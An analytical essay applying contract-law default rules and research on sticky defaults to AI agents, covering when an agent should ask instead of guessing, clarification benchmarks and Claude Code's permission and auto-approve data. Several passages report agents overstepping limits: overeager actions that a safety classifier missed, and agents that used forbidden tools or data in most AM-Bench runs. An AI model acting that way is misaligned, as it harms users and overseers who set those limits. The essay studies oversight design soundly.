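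Stopping also reveals nothing unless the assistant explains what it needs to know. If it reports only that the request was unclear, the user may repeat the same four words. It should tell her that it found branches on both her laptop and the server and doesn't know whether she meant both. A penalty works only if somebody can respond to it, so Elhauge would use a similar technique for statutes only where the legislature is likely to react.

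### Why the gap is there

Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, argues that the right way to fill a gap in a contract depends on why the parties left it. In his example, a lease doesn't state the rent, and a reasonable rent would be between $3,000 and $5,000 a month. If the parties left the rent out to save trouble and expected an ordinary one, a court should choose something like $4,000. If the landlord drafted the lease vaguely and could easily have been clear, a penalty default would set the rent at $3,000.

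Sometimes the parties deliberately leave the rent "to be agreed". Ben-Shahar would then let either party enforce the lease, but only on the terms most favourable to the other. A tenant who enforced it would pay $5,000, and a landlord who enforced it would collect only $3,000. Ben-Shahar thinks neither $4,000 nor a penalty is right here, because each side kept the power to refuse.

In a 1961 California case, a contract promised 16 of the seller's 450 acres for $50,000 but left open which ones. When the seller backed out, the court held that the buyer could enforce the sale for whatever 16 acres the seller chose, rather than throwing out the contract or picking a reasonable plot itself.

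A user also sometimes leaves a point open on purpose. She might tell an agent to tidy the project and add that the team will decide about the release branches later. An agent that filled this gap with the typical answer would make a decision she had reserved. Following the California court, it should leave the choice about the branches to her. It can meanwhile do the parts of the job that every sensible reading of her instruction allows, such as listing the branches and noting which are finished. This fits Ben-Shahar's wider argument that courts shouldn't have to choose between enforcing everything and enforcing nothing when people have agreed on only part of a deal.

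On his account, a penalty fits best when one party is responsible for the vagueness and could easily have fixed it. The user with the old branches only partly meets this condition. She could easily have added "local", but it may never have occurred to her that the agent could reach the server.

### Users have little to hide

The main difficulty in applying *Hadley* to assistants is that a user doesn't bargain with her assistant. The miller keeps quiet because speaking would raise his price. If an assistant learns that a user's files are irreplaceable and takes more care, she benefits, and at most she waits a little longer and pays for some extra computing.

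Most gaps in instructions come from haste or oversight, and warning users in advance about an unwelcome default does little to prevent them. Someone who doesn't realise she has left a gap can't respond to a rule about gaps, just as the millers in *Hadley* would have gained nothing from the rule in that case if they hadn't known their shaft was the only one. Telling new users that the assistant will stop if they are vague probably wouldn't make their first instructions much clearer.

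A question at the moment of action doesn't have this weakness, because the assistant points out the gap and the user needn't have foreseen it. The assistant does have to notice the gap and ask a sensible question, and whether current agents can do this needs to be tested by experiment. For most ordinary instructions, then, the reason to stop and ask is the same as the reason for the missing-quantity rule. It takes less effort for the user to say what they want beforehand than for someone to reconstruct it or repair the result later.

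There could be exceptions. If developers began to insure users against agents' mistakes and charged more when more was at stake, a user with irreplaceable files would have the same reason as the miller to keep quiet about them. An employee might also prefer a vague instruction that lets an agent do something her company's administrator would refuse if she spelled it out. The rule in *Hadley* would fit such cases quite well, because the assistant could refuse to go beyond ordinary handling until the user described what she wanted.

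### What the developer knows

Craswell mentions a general difficulty with penalty defaults, which is that it may not be clear which party is better informed. With AI assistants, the user knows her goal best, but the developer knows much more about how often the agent misreads a request or deletes the wrong thing. A default that makes the agent stop at gaps in its instructions puts pressure on the user to explain her goal. It can also put pressure on the developer, since a developer that wants people to give its agent more freedom has to persuade them that this is safe.

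Craswell describes how changing a default can correct buyers' mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose a seller owes only a small payment if it breaks a contract, but the buyer believes it owes a large one. She may buy too little insurance as a result. If the law makes the large payment the default, her belief becomes true. A seller who wants to owe less must then write that into the contract, which tells the buyer what she will actually get.

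Many users may likewise assume that an agent will ask before it deletes anything important. If ask-first is the default, they are right. A developer that wants the agent to act without asking then has to invite users to switch, and they learn from the invitation that the agent can act on its own. A cautious user might want to know how often this goes wrong before she accepts, which gives the developer a reason to publish the agent's failure rates.

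The evidence so far only weakly supports this inference. OpenAI published figures on its automated reviewer while that option was still off by default for customers, which fits the argument. But Anthropic also reported results for auto mode when it made the mode the default, so a restrictive default can't be the only reason developers publish results. Companies have other reasons, including competition for cautious business customers.

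The pressure is also weak if the developer controls the default, because it can lift the restriction, as Anthropic did. A restrictive default can penalize the developer only if someone else controls it. For example, a company's administrator can keep every employee on ask-first until the developer provides figures that satisfy her.

A regulator could require every developer to use ask-first unless it had disclosed how its agent performs without supervision and what it does to limit the damage. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, describes similar environmental rules, which apply only if a company fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own.

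Boardman's findings on insurance suggest that this default may not lead developers to disclose. If every developer faced the same restriction, none would lose customers to a less restricted rival by staying silent, and users would have to put up with all the interruptions. The incentive to disclose may still be stronger than it is in insurance, because a developer whose disclosures freed it from ask-first could offer a noticeably faster product than its competitors, while few people choose an insurer because it has rewritten an exclusion.

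Users would also have to understand what they were told. A new user who read that Anthropic's original classifier missed 17% of overeager actions could easily think that 17% of everything the agent does goes wrong, when the figure covers only actions the classifier should have blocked. To decide whether to change the default, she would also need to know how often the agent attempts such actions in work like hers, and how much she would lose if one got through.

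## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

Unlike a court, an assistant encounters a gap in the user's instructions while she can still fill it, so it can ask her what she meant if the answer is worth the interruption.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Suppose an assistant's best reading of an instruction is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the user loses *L*, measured in minutes of her time. Reading and answering a question takes her *a* minutes. Let *r* be the share of errors that an answer prevents, which may be less than one because she may misunderstand the question or the assistant may misunderstand her reply.

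If the assistant guesses, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks, she spends *a* and still bears the errors that her answer fails to remove, which cost (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking is therefore better when

*r*(1 − *p*)*L* > *a*

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure it has understood a request, and the user can rule out any error by spending one minute answering a question. If a wrong guess would take 5 minutes to fix, asking saves an average of 15 seconds of fixing but takes a minute, so the assistant should guess. If a wrong guess would take 120 minutes to fix, asking saves an average of 6 minutes of fixing, so the assistant should ask. The two options take the same time on average when a wrong guess would take 20 minutes to fix.

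Under the same rule, an assistant needs a confidence of 1 − *a*/(*rL*) before it guesses. If a question takes one minute to answer, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cost of a wrong guess | Confidence needed if answers remove every error | Confidence needed if answers remove half |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 20 minutes | 95% | 90% |
| 120 minutes | 99.2% | 98.3% |

For the user with the old branches, *L* should include her colleagues' time. If the agent were 90% sure that she meant the server too, and restoring the branches would take her team three hours, a one-minute question would save her team 18 minutes on average.

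Asking has a bigger downside when the user is away, because she also bears any harm from delaying the task. An agent can reduce this downside by finishing the parts that don't depend on her answer and asking all its questions together.

The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 99.5% sure and a mistake would waste 120 minutes. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.6 minutes and guess. If it is actually right only 80% of the time in such cases, the user loses 24 minutes on average when it guesses. An assistant that hasn't noticed a second possible reading of a request is overconfident in the same way, even if its arithmetic is correct.

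### An email assistant from 1999

This approach comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted to, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

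Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the service and another for when she doesn't. LookOut weights these values by the probability that she wants it and picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if she wants an appointment and 0 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.9 and 0.7 respectively, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.9. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability is below about 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 87.5%, and act when it is higher.

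These thresholds should depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. Someone in a rush loses more when the program fails to help, so the threshold for acting should be lower. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. A default level of autonomy can therefore be a pair of numbers, which gives users finer control than a choice between a few modes.

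Horvitz also recommended that a program do less, but do it correctly, under uncertainty. If LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose.

LookOut only had to estimate how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule something. A general-purpose agent today has a harder task in one respect, because it first has to notice that an instruction could mean more than one thing.

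### Do agents notice that something is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote a shortened version of each problem that left out important details. An agent received either the full or the shortened version and could ask questions. GPT-4o also played the user and answered from the full description.

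When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, failed to ask on 44% of the shortened problems and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When the instructions called questions critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder, by contrast, never asked, whatever the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, given the strongest encouragement, asked on nearly every problem, including 93% of the complete ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the encouragement grew stronger. A developer can't assume that a sentence in the prompt will make an agent ask at the right times.

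These models are now old, and the shortened problems left out so much that the gaps should have been obvious. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, contains gaps that an agent finds only after it starts exploring the task. Its score combines the share of questions that address a real gap with the share of gaps that the agent asks about, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Some agents failed because they confidently believed something false and never saw the gap. Others recognised that they were unsure but still made errors, or asked questions too broad to be useful.

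Training can improve how assistants ask for clarification. When Scale AI trained a fairly small model on a version of the score, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of work. Another trained agent, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in one test. When the test also included complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of cases.

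Agents seem to handle missing constraints especially badly. Some requests in *AM-Bench*, which tested models from 2026, left out a rule about what the agent could do or which data it could use. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they obeyed the unstated rule in only 4.7% of runs, and no run did both. The test is harsh because the tasks included tools that led to forbidden material, and an agent can obey a rule it doesn't know only through luck or caution. But agents could have asked, and they rarely did when a constraint was unclear.

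The software around the model also affected how often agents asked. *AM-Bench* ran each model in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. In one harness, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The differences between models were smaller. A company that builds a product on someone else's model therefore has a good deal of influence over how often the product asks, even if it can't retrain the model.

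### How much do the answers help?

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the shortened problems. The agents' success rates were up to 74% higher than when they worked without answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full descriptions, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%.

The better agents asked different questions from the weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find there, such as how the program was supposed to behave. With roughly four questions per problem, it obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a user might not know. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the code for them even after getting an answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) builds on the same distinction.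 It measures which kinds of missing information matter most for success and which questions users can answer, then uses the results to train a model.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most demanding test of this kind. Its 100 tasks are built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the software passed every test.

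GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Li, Wang and colleagues ran two weaker models under three conditions to measure how much the answers contributed.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no answers | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with answers | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

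These results give a rough estimate of *r*, the share of errors that answers remove. Complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate by 69 percentage points, and asking questions raised it by 43, or 62% as much. For GLM-5.3 Flash the share was 52%. If *r* is 0.62, an assistant that is 95% sure should ask about mistakes that would waste more than about 32 minutes, instead of 20. But the estimate covers a whole conversation, and a single question may remove a larger or smaller share of errors.

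Some of the remaining errors came from misunderstanding. Li, Wang and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements after its conversation with the client. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 6.4% of an agent's answers were wrong about requirements the client had fully explained. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would have noticed the gaps unprompted, because their instructions were to clarify the important details.

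Asking helped much less in Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested agents that operate a web browser. Simulated users with different ages, jobs and levels of expertise rewrote 74 tasks in their own words. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. Li, Cao and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, but its score on the rewritten instructions did not improve, going from 43.4% to 42.1%.

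One reason is that missing information wasn't the main problem. In about 60% of the cases where a rewritten request lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user said and got it wrong. Only 17% of the cases were due entirely to requirements the user had never mentioned. The agents also tended to ask about the wrong things, and only 24% of their questions in the main experiment were about something the user had left out. An agent that has to ask before it has looked at the website may not know what to ask.

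The scoring may also understate the value of asking. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask about the original instructions for tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated users replied with new constraints. The scoring still used the original instruction, so an agent could lose points for doing what its user had just asked. In 11% of the cases where a rewritten request lowered the score, the agent had stopped because the user wanted to review a draft or take the last step herself.

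Questions therefore seem to help most when the instruction lacks something essential and the agent already has some idea of what is missing. They do little for an agent that can't carry out a clear instruction. *AM-Bench* also estimates how much agents would gain if every question they asked got a complete answer. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% for requests with no stated goal. For requests with a missing constraint, so few agents asked questions that success would rise only from zero to 3.2%.

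The users in *Ambig-SWE*, *SWE-Clar* and *PersonaCUABench* were language models, which replied at once and without fatigue. In *SWE-Clar*, another model checked each reply for accuracy before the agent saw it. Such experiments can measure how much an answer helps, but not how much of a burden it is for a person to give one.

### When to check during a long task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) measured people's time. It extended Horvitz's approach from a single decision to a task with many steps, where the agent may build on an early mistake.

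In the first part of one study, eight people supervised real agents. When the final result was wrong, they usually read the record from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything after that point. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the work.

Zhou and colleagues used this behaviour to build a model that schedules checkpoints. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds the time the user needs to look at the result to the expected time for finding and correcting any errors since the last check and redoing the affected work. It works backwards from the final step to find the schedule with the lowest total time. Checking too often wastes time on steps that were fine, while checking too rarely means the agent has more work to redo after an error.

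Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping basket, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Most participants preferred the checkpoints and said these didn't disrupt their work.

The benefit of checkpoints depended on when the agent made its error. They cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. In the rule, *L* is largest at the start because all the later work may depend on the first few choices. So an agent should be more willing to ask early in a task. Human clients also tend to explain things early. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the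 first quarter of the conversation.

The time saving probably doesn't carry over to current agents. Zhou and colleagues based their schedules on an agent that would finish only about a third of its tasks without a mistake, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With a more reliable agent, many checkpoints would interrupt the user unnecessarily. The model accounts for the agent's accuracy, so it would schedule fewer checkpoints, but the saving would still be smaller.

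The model also counts only time, so it treats an email to the wrong person as a step to redo, although nobody can unsend it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could have compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is. This fits the ask-or-guess rule, because a large enough *L* justifies a question even when the assistant is almost certain.

Participants sometimes misjudged when to check. Many considered online shopping trivial and expected few interruptions, even though agents often failed at it. Checks scheduled according to real error rates can therefore annoy people by interrupting tasks they consider easy.

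### Why Claude Code stops

Experiments can't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at real sessions with Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and Anthropic had Claude group the common reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
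| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first and third reasons, which together make up 48%, concern what the user wants. Offering a choice between approaches was much more common than asking what a vague request meant. It may also be easier, because the agent has already identified the alternatives and the user only has to pick one.

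Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This increase fits the ask-or-guess rule, since a harder task leaves more room for misreading and usually takes longer to redo. On the most complex tasks, Claude also asked more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers. Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions, and features such as plan mode may have affected the results. Claude also did the classification, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the conversations by hand. The list of reasons isn't exhaustive.

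Users' reasons for interrupting Claude suggest that it missed some gaps. In 32% of interruptions, the user stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude could probably have asked about some of these points, but others may have been ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The figures also predate auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions, so Claude Code may now ask less often. A fair comparison would need to count both the questions it no longer asks and the wrong guesses it makes instead.

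Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude judged that only 0.8% of them were irreversible. If that is roughly right, an agent could ask before every irreversible action and still work without interruption most of the time. But Claude judged each action without seeing the rest of the session, and a reversible action can still do harm.

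### Would users write fuller instructions?

An assistant that stops when an instruction leaves something out might also change how people write their next instruction. In theory, an information-forcing default has this effect, but none of these experiments tests it. The benchmarks give the agent a fixed instruction and score what happens next, and Anthropic's data don't compare users of more and less literal agents. *AM-Bench* advises people to say first which operations and data they permit, but it doesn't test whether using a literal agent would lead them to do so.

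A developer could test this by randomly giving new users one of three agents. One would fill gaps in instructions itself, one would ask about them, and one would do only what the instructions clearly covered and report what it left undone. After a month, the developer could give all three groups the same new tasks and compare how much detail each group put in its instructions. The tasks would have to be the same because people who trust an agent less may give it simpler work, which needs less explanation.

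An agent that asks might not lead users to write fuller instructions. Suppose a user tells her agent to "clean up old branches" and it leaves the server's branches alone. If she wants those deleted too, she has to write a second instruction, so she may mention the server at the start next time. If the agent asks about the server instead, she can answer in one word. She may reasonably keep writing the same short instruction, because answering a good question is easier than thinking of every detail in advance.

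## How often do people change a default?

The harm from a badly chosen default depends on how many people keep it. In the 70/30 example, ask-first had the lower average loss when more than 8% of users never changed a setting. A default is sticky if many people keep it even when another option would suit them better. Economists have mostly studied stickiness in pension plans, where they can compare people who joined the same company under different defaults.

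### Automatic pension enrolment

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, which invests part of an employee's pay for retirement, often with a contribution from the employer. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large health-care and insurance company that changed its plan on 1 April 1998. Before then, employees had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator to join. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment with a low return. These employees could leave the plan, save more or choose another fund at any time.

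Madrian and Shea compared these employees with people hired during the previous year, who also became eligible on 1 April 1998 but had to sign up. Neither group got the employer's matching contribution until they had worked there for a year. According to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, a business-school summary of the research, automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees.

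Automatic enrolment also changed how much people saved and how they invested it. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes the published version of the study, which found that the vast majority of participants kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund. Only a tiny fraction of employees who weren't subject to automatic enrolment had chosen that combination. The company matched half of employees' contributions, up to 6% of pay, so anyone who stayed at the default 3% after the first year gave up half of the available match.

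Simulations in the earlier version of the paper suggested that automatic enrolment might reduce total saving after a few years. If half the employees at a hypothetical company join by choice and save 7% of their pay, the average across all employees is 3.5%. If the company instead enrols everyone at 3%, and 90% stay at that rate while the rest opt out, the average is 2.7%. More people save, but some who would have chosen a higher rate never change the default.

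The difference in participation also shrinks with time. At one firm described in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of employees who had to sign up for themselves were in the plan after one month, and 80% were in it after 20 months. Many of them had wanted to join all along but were slow to sign up.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the effect of automatic savings policies lasts in the long run. They studied nine firms that introduced such policies between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Some firms enrolled people automatically, others added auto-escalation, which raises an employee's saving rate every year unless she declines, and three introduced both at once.

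Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and auto-escalation raised it by 0.2%. The average increase across all nine firms was 0.6%, whereas the methods of the early studies would have given 2.6%. The increase is 77% smaller, but that doesn't mean 77% fewer people kept the default. Part of the difference comes from features of pensions that have no equivalent in software. Employees who leave a job early forfeit some of their employer's contributions, and people who change jobs cash out 42% of their balances.

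Employees who had to sign up for themselves raised their saving rates faster than those the company had enrolled, so the two groups' rates converged. People also declined automatic increases in their saving rate (auto-escalation) far more often than economists had expected. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85%, but it mostly counted people before their first scheduled increase. In 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The result was similar in a state-run scheme in Oregon, where only 47% accepted the first increase even among savers who had never touched their settings.

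Plans run by the investment company Vanguard had higher acceptance, at around 60% in each of the first three years. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases may have been more noticeable to employees in their own sample. If so, whether people keep a default depends partly on whether they notice it taking effect. A user whose assistant becomes slightly more independent with each update may have no reminder to reconsider, unlike an employee whose pay falls every January.

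### How much default effects vary

Pension enrolment is one of the best-known successes for defaults, so it may not be typical. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in all. Each compared an opt-out default, where people get something unless they decline it, with an opt-in default, where they get it only if they ask. The choices ranged from organ donation and medical care to consumer purchases and green energy.

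On average, the opt-out default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons where people made a yes-or-no choice, it raised uptake by about 27 percentage points.

A simple model can be used to estimate how many people keep whichever default they get. Suppose a share *f* of people do so, and a share *p* of the others choose the option under either default. Uptake is then *f* + (1 − *f*)*p* under the opt-out default and (1 − *f*)*p* under the opt-in default. The difference is *f*, so a gap of 27 points implies that *f* is about 27%, more than three times the threshold in the 70/30 example. This estimate is too high if the default also changes the minds of people who make a choice.

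The effects varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect and ten showed no clear effect. In the other two, people chose the option less often when it was the default. About 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Before this analysis, some researchers had described default effects as "both powerful and law-like". *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) quotes that description and contrasts it with the spread of results.

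Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and apparently smaller effects on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold firmer views on the environment than on products. They also checked whether journals had published only studies where the default worked, and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing.

A developer therefore can't assume that 27% of its users will keep whatever mode they start in. The analysis covers studies found by May 2017, before coding agents existed. Most of its comparisons involved a single decision, whereas someone who uses an agent every day has many chances to reconsider.

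### Do defaults change what people want?

The simple model assumes that people know what they want and that some of them don't act on it. Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, tested whether a legal default also changes their preferences. He asked 151 first-year law students to advise an imaginary delivery company, NextDay, on a contract with a mail-order gift business. The students considered three issues, including whether NextDay should compensate a customer for indirect losses from a late delivery (the question in *Hadley v. Baxendale*) and whether events that made delivery impossible should excuse the company.

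Students received different versions of each issue, which differed mainly in which term would apply if the contract said nothing. Korobkin told them to ignore what they had learned about contract law and rely on the description they were given. A NextDay lawyer's advice should depend on what a term is worth to the company, which was the same in every version. But the students' preferences shifted towards whichever term they had been told was the default.

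An earlier experiment by the law professor Stewart Schwab had found little or no such effect. Pairs of students negotiated a union contract, and one question was whether management could move work to non-union plants. The pairs agreed on a clause about relocation 57.4% of the time when the default allowed such moves and 51.9% of the time when it prohibited them, a difference small enough to be chance. Korobkin points out that Schwab's students knew exactly how many points each outcome was worth to them, while his own students had to judge for themselves, as real lawyers do.

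If that explains the difference, a default has the most influence on people who can't easily work out what the alternatives are worth. Most users of an agent are in this position, because they can't know how often it will misread them. Korobkin's evidence is limited because his participants were students with no money at stake, and they were advising a client instead of choosing for themselves.

His result also complicates the majoritarian approach. A developer that surveys people who have used auto mode for three months may find that most of them like it, but some of them might have come to prefer manual approval if they had used that for three months instead. Surveying people before they have used either mode avoids this problem, but their answers will be less informed.

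### Why people keep a default

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that changing it takes a little work now, while the benefit comes later, so they put it off. Madrian and Shea thought that procrastination explained much of what they saw. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how hard each default was to leave, and found no relationship between that difficulty and the size of the default's effect. This is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the studies had deliberately varied the difficulty. Governments do vary it. Chile once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

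People may also read a default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea found signs that employees took the 3% rate and the money market fund as investment advice from their company. In the 58 comparisons, defaults that looked more like an endorsement had larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research showing that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them. A user who trusts Anthropic may infer that its engineers consider the starting mode safe for her work, though they know nothing about her work.

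A third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In an experiment that Korobkin describes, people who had just been given a mug typically wanted $5.25 to part with it, while people without one would pay only $2.25 to $2.75. People who think of the default as something they already have will weigh what they lose by leaving it more heavily than what they gain. Car insurance may show the same tendency. In the 1980s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between cheaper policies with limited rights to sue and more expensive ones with fuller rights. Most drivers in each state had the default, which was limited rights in New Jersey and full rights in Pennsylvania.

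We can't tell from the insurance example whether drivers were too busy to change the default or trusted the state's choice. The reason matters because a more convenient button would help people leave a default if effort keeps them on it, but if they take the default as advice, the developer needs to tell them whom it suits.

### Leaving a default without knowing enough

*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) argues that the effort of changing a default gets too much attention. It distinguishes this "mechanical" effort from the effort of finding out which option is better. Ticking a different box on a pension form takes seconds, but working out how much to save means forecasting a lifetime's income and spending.

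Many scholars assume that people who can't easily learn about the alternatives will keep the default. Some evidence for this comes from a study in Afghanistan that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite, in which employees were considerably more likely to leave a default saving rate after a financial consultation. But Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that people who find it too hard to become informed may also leave a default on a hunch, and they call a default "slippery" when people do this.

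Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user whose work is easy to restore gains 5 units by switching off approval prompts, while a user whose work is not easy to restore loses 30. One user doesn't know how easily her work could be restored. Changing the setting takes 1 unit of effort, and finding out how well her work is backed up takes 6.

If she thinks there is an 80% chance that her work is easy to restore, switching off the prompts without checking would leave her 3 units worse off on average. Checking first would bring an average benefit of only 3.2 units and take 6 units of effort, so she keeps the prompts. If she puts the chance at 90%, switching without checking would leave her 0.5 units better off on average, and checking would still take more effort than it saves, so she switches them off. She doesn't check in either case, so a small difference in her guess determines whether she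 keeps the default. If checking took only 1 unit of effort, she would check in both cases and choose correctly.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite evidence from pensions that about 60% of employees left the traditional default of saving nothing, and that a similar share left the 3% default. They believe that much of this opting out was uninformed. The figures seem to contradict Madrian and Shea, who found that most participants stayed at 3%, but those participants had been in their jobs for 15 months at most. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar stress that pension defaults retain fewer people as time passes.

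This argument matters for agents because users can usually leave a mode with little effort, but judging whether it suits them takes much more. Letting people switch easily therefore doesn't ensure that they end up in the right mode. A user annoyed by her tenth prompt of the morning can turn the prompts off at once, and may never learn how much they were protecting.

### What Claude Code's users changed

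Software designers often say that fewer than 5% of users ever change a setting. Unless a study supports it, this claim is an anecdote, and it is wrong about Claude Code. Anthropic published several figures from the period when Claude Code asked for approval by default.

| What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% |
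| Sessions with full auto-approve, among users with about 750 sessions | over 40% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The others come from its announcement that auto mode would become the default, which gives figures up to June. The rows measure different things, so 62% and 25% can both be correct. Three of the rows count sessions, which gives heavy users more weight. If one person runs 90 sessions without prompts and nine people run ten each with prompts, half the sessions have no prompts, but only a tenth of users have turned prompts off.

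The 62% is a share of users, and it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. A user who did so for one harmless command in January and has approved everything else by hand since is included, even though she has mostly kept the default.

A rule that allows shell commands can also be narrow or broad, and most were broad. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. These appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who had written a rule had allowed Claude to run almost any command. The share of users with a rule was rising by about one percentage point a week.

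Some of these users may have made the uninformed opt-out that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe. Someone who allows every Python command may only want Claude to run her tests without asking, and may not realise that a Python program can also delete her files. Programmers are more likely than most people to know this, but the figures don't show how many had thought about it.

The rise from 20% to over 40% has several possible causes. People may come to trust the agent as they use it. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have been adjusting the product to preferences they had from the start. The comparison also groups users by how much they have used Claude Code, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been keener on autonomy from the beginning than those who stopped after 20.

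People who left the default didn't necessarily stop supervising. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users approve each step beforehand.

None of these figures measures stickiness exactly, because they don't show what the remaining users wanted. At most 38% had neither bypassed prompts nor clicked "don't ask again", and some of them had probably reduced their prompts in other ways, such as choosing auto mode when it was optional. People who kept every prompt may have liked being asked, or may never have thought about it. Only those who never thought about it count towards the share who never switch in the 70/30 example.

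### Why programmers may be unusual

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. If a programmer loses a minute a day to approval prompts, she can spend five minutes changing her settings and recover that time within a week. By contrast, an employee choosing a pension fund may wait thirty years to benefit from the choice, and won't notice the missing benefit in the meantime.

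Programmers also know how to change software. Writing a rule for shell commands requires knowing what they are, and many developers routinely adjust their tools. Someone who uses an assistant twice a week to sort her email has less skill, less practice and much less to gain. So the figures for Claude Code probably overstate how many people would change an office assistant's settings. This has mattered more since late October 2026, when auto mode began to spread to most Claude apps.

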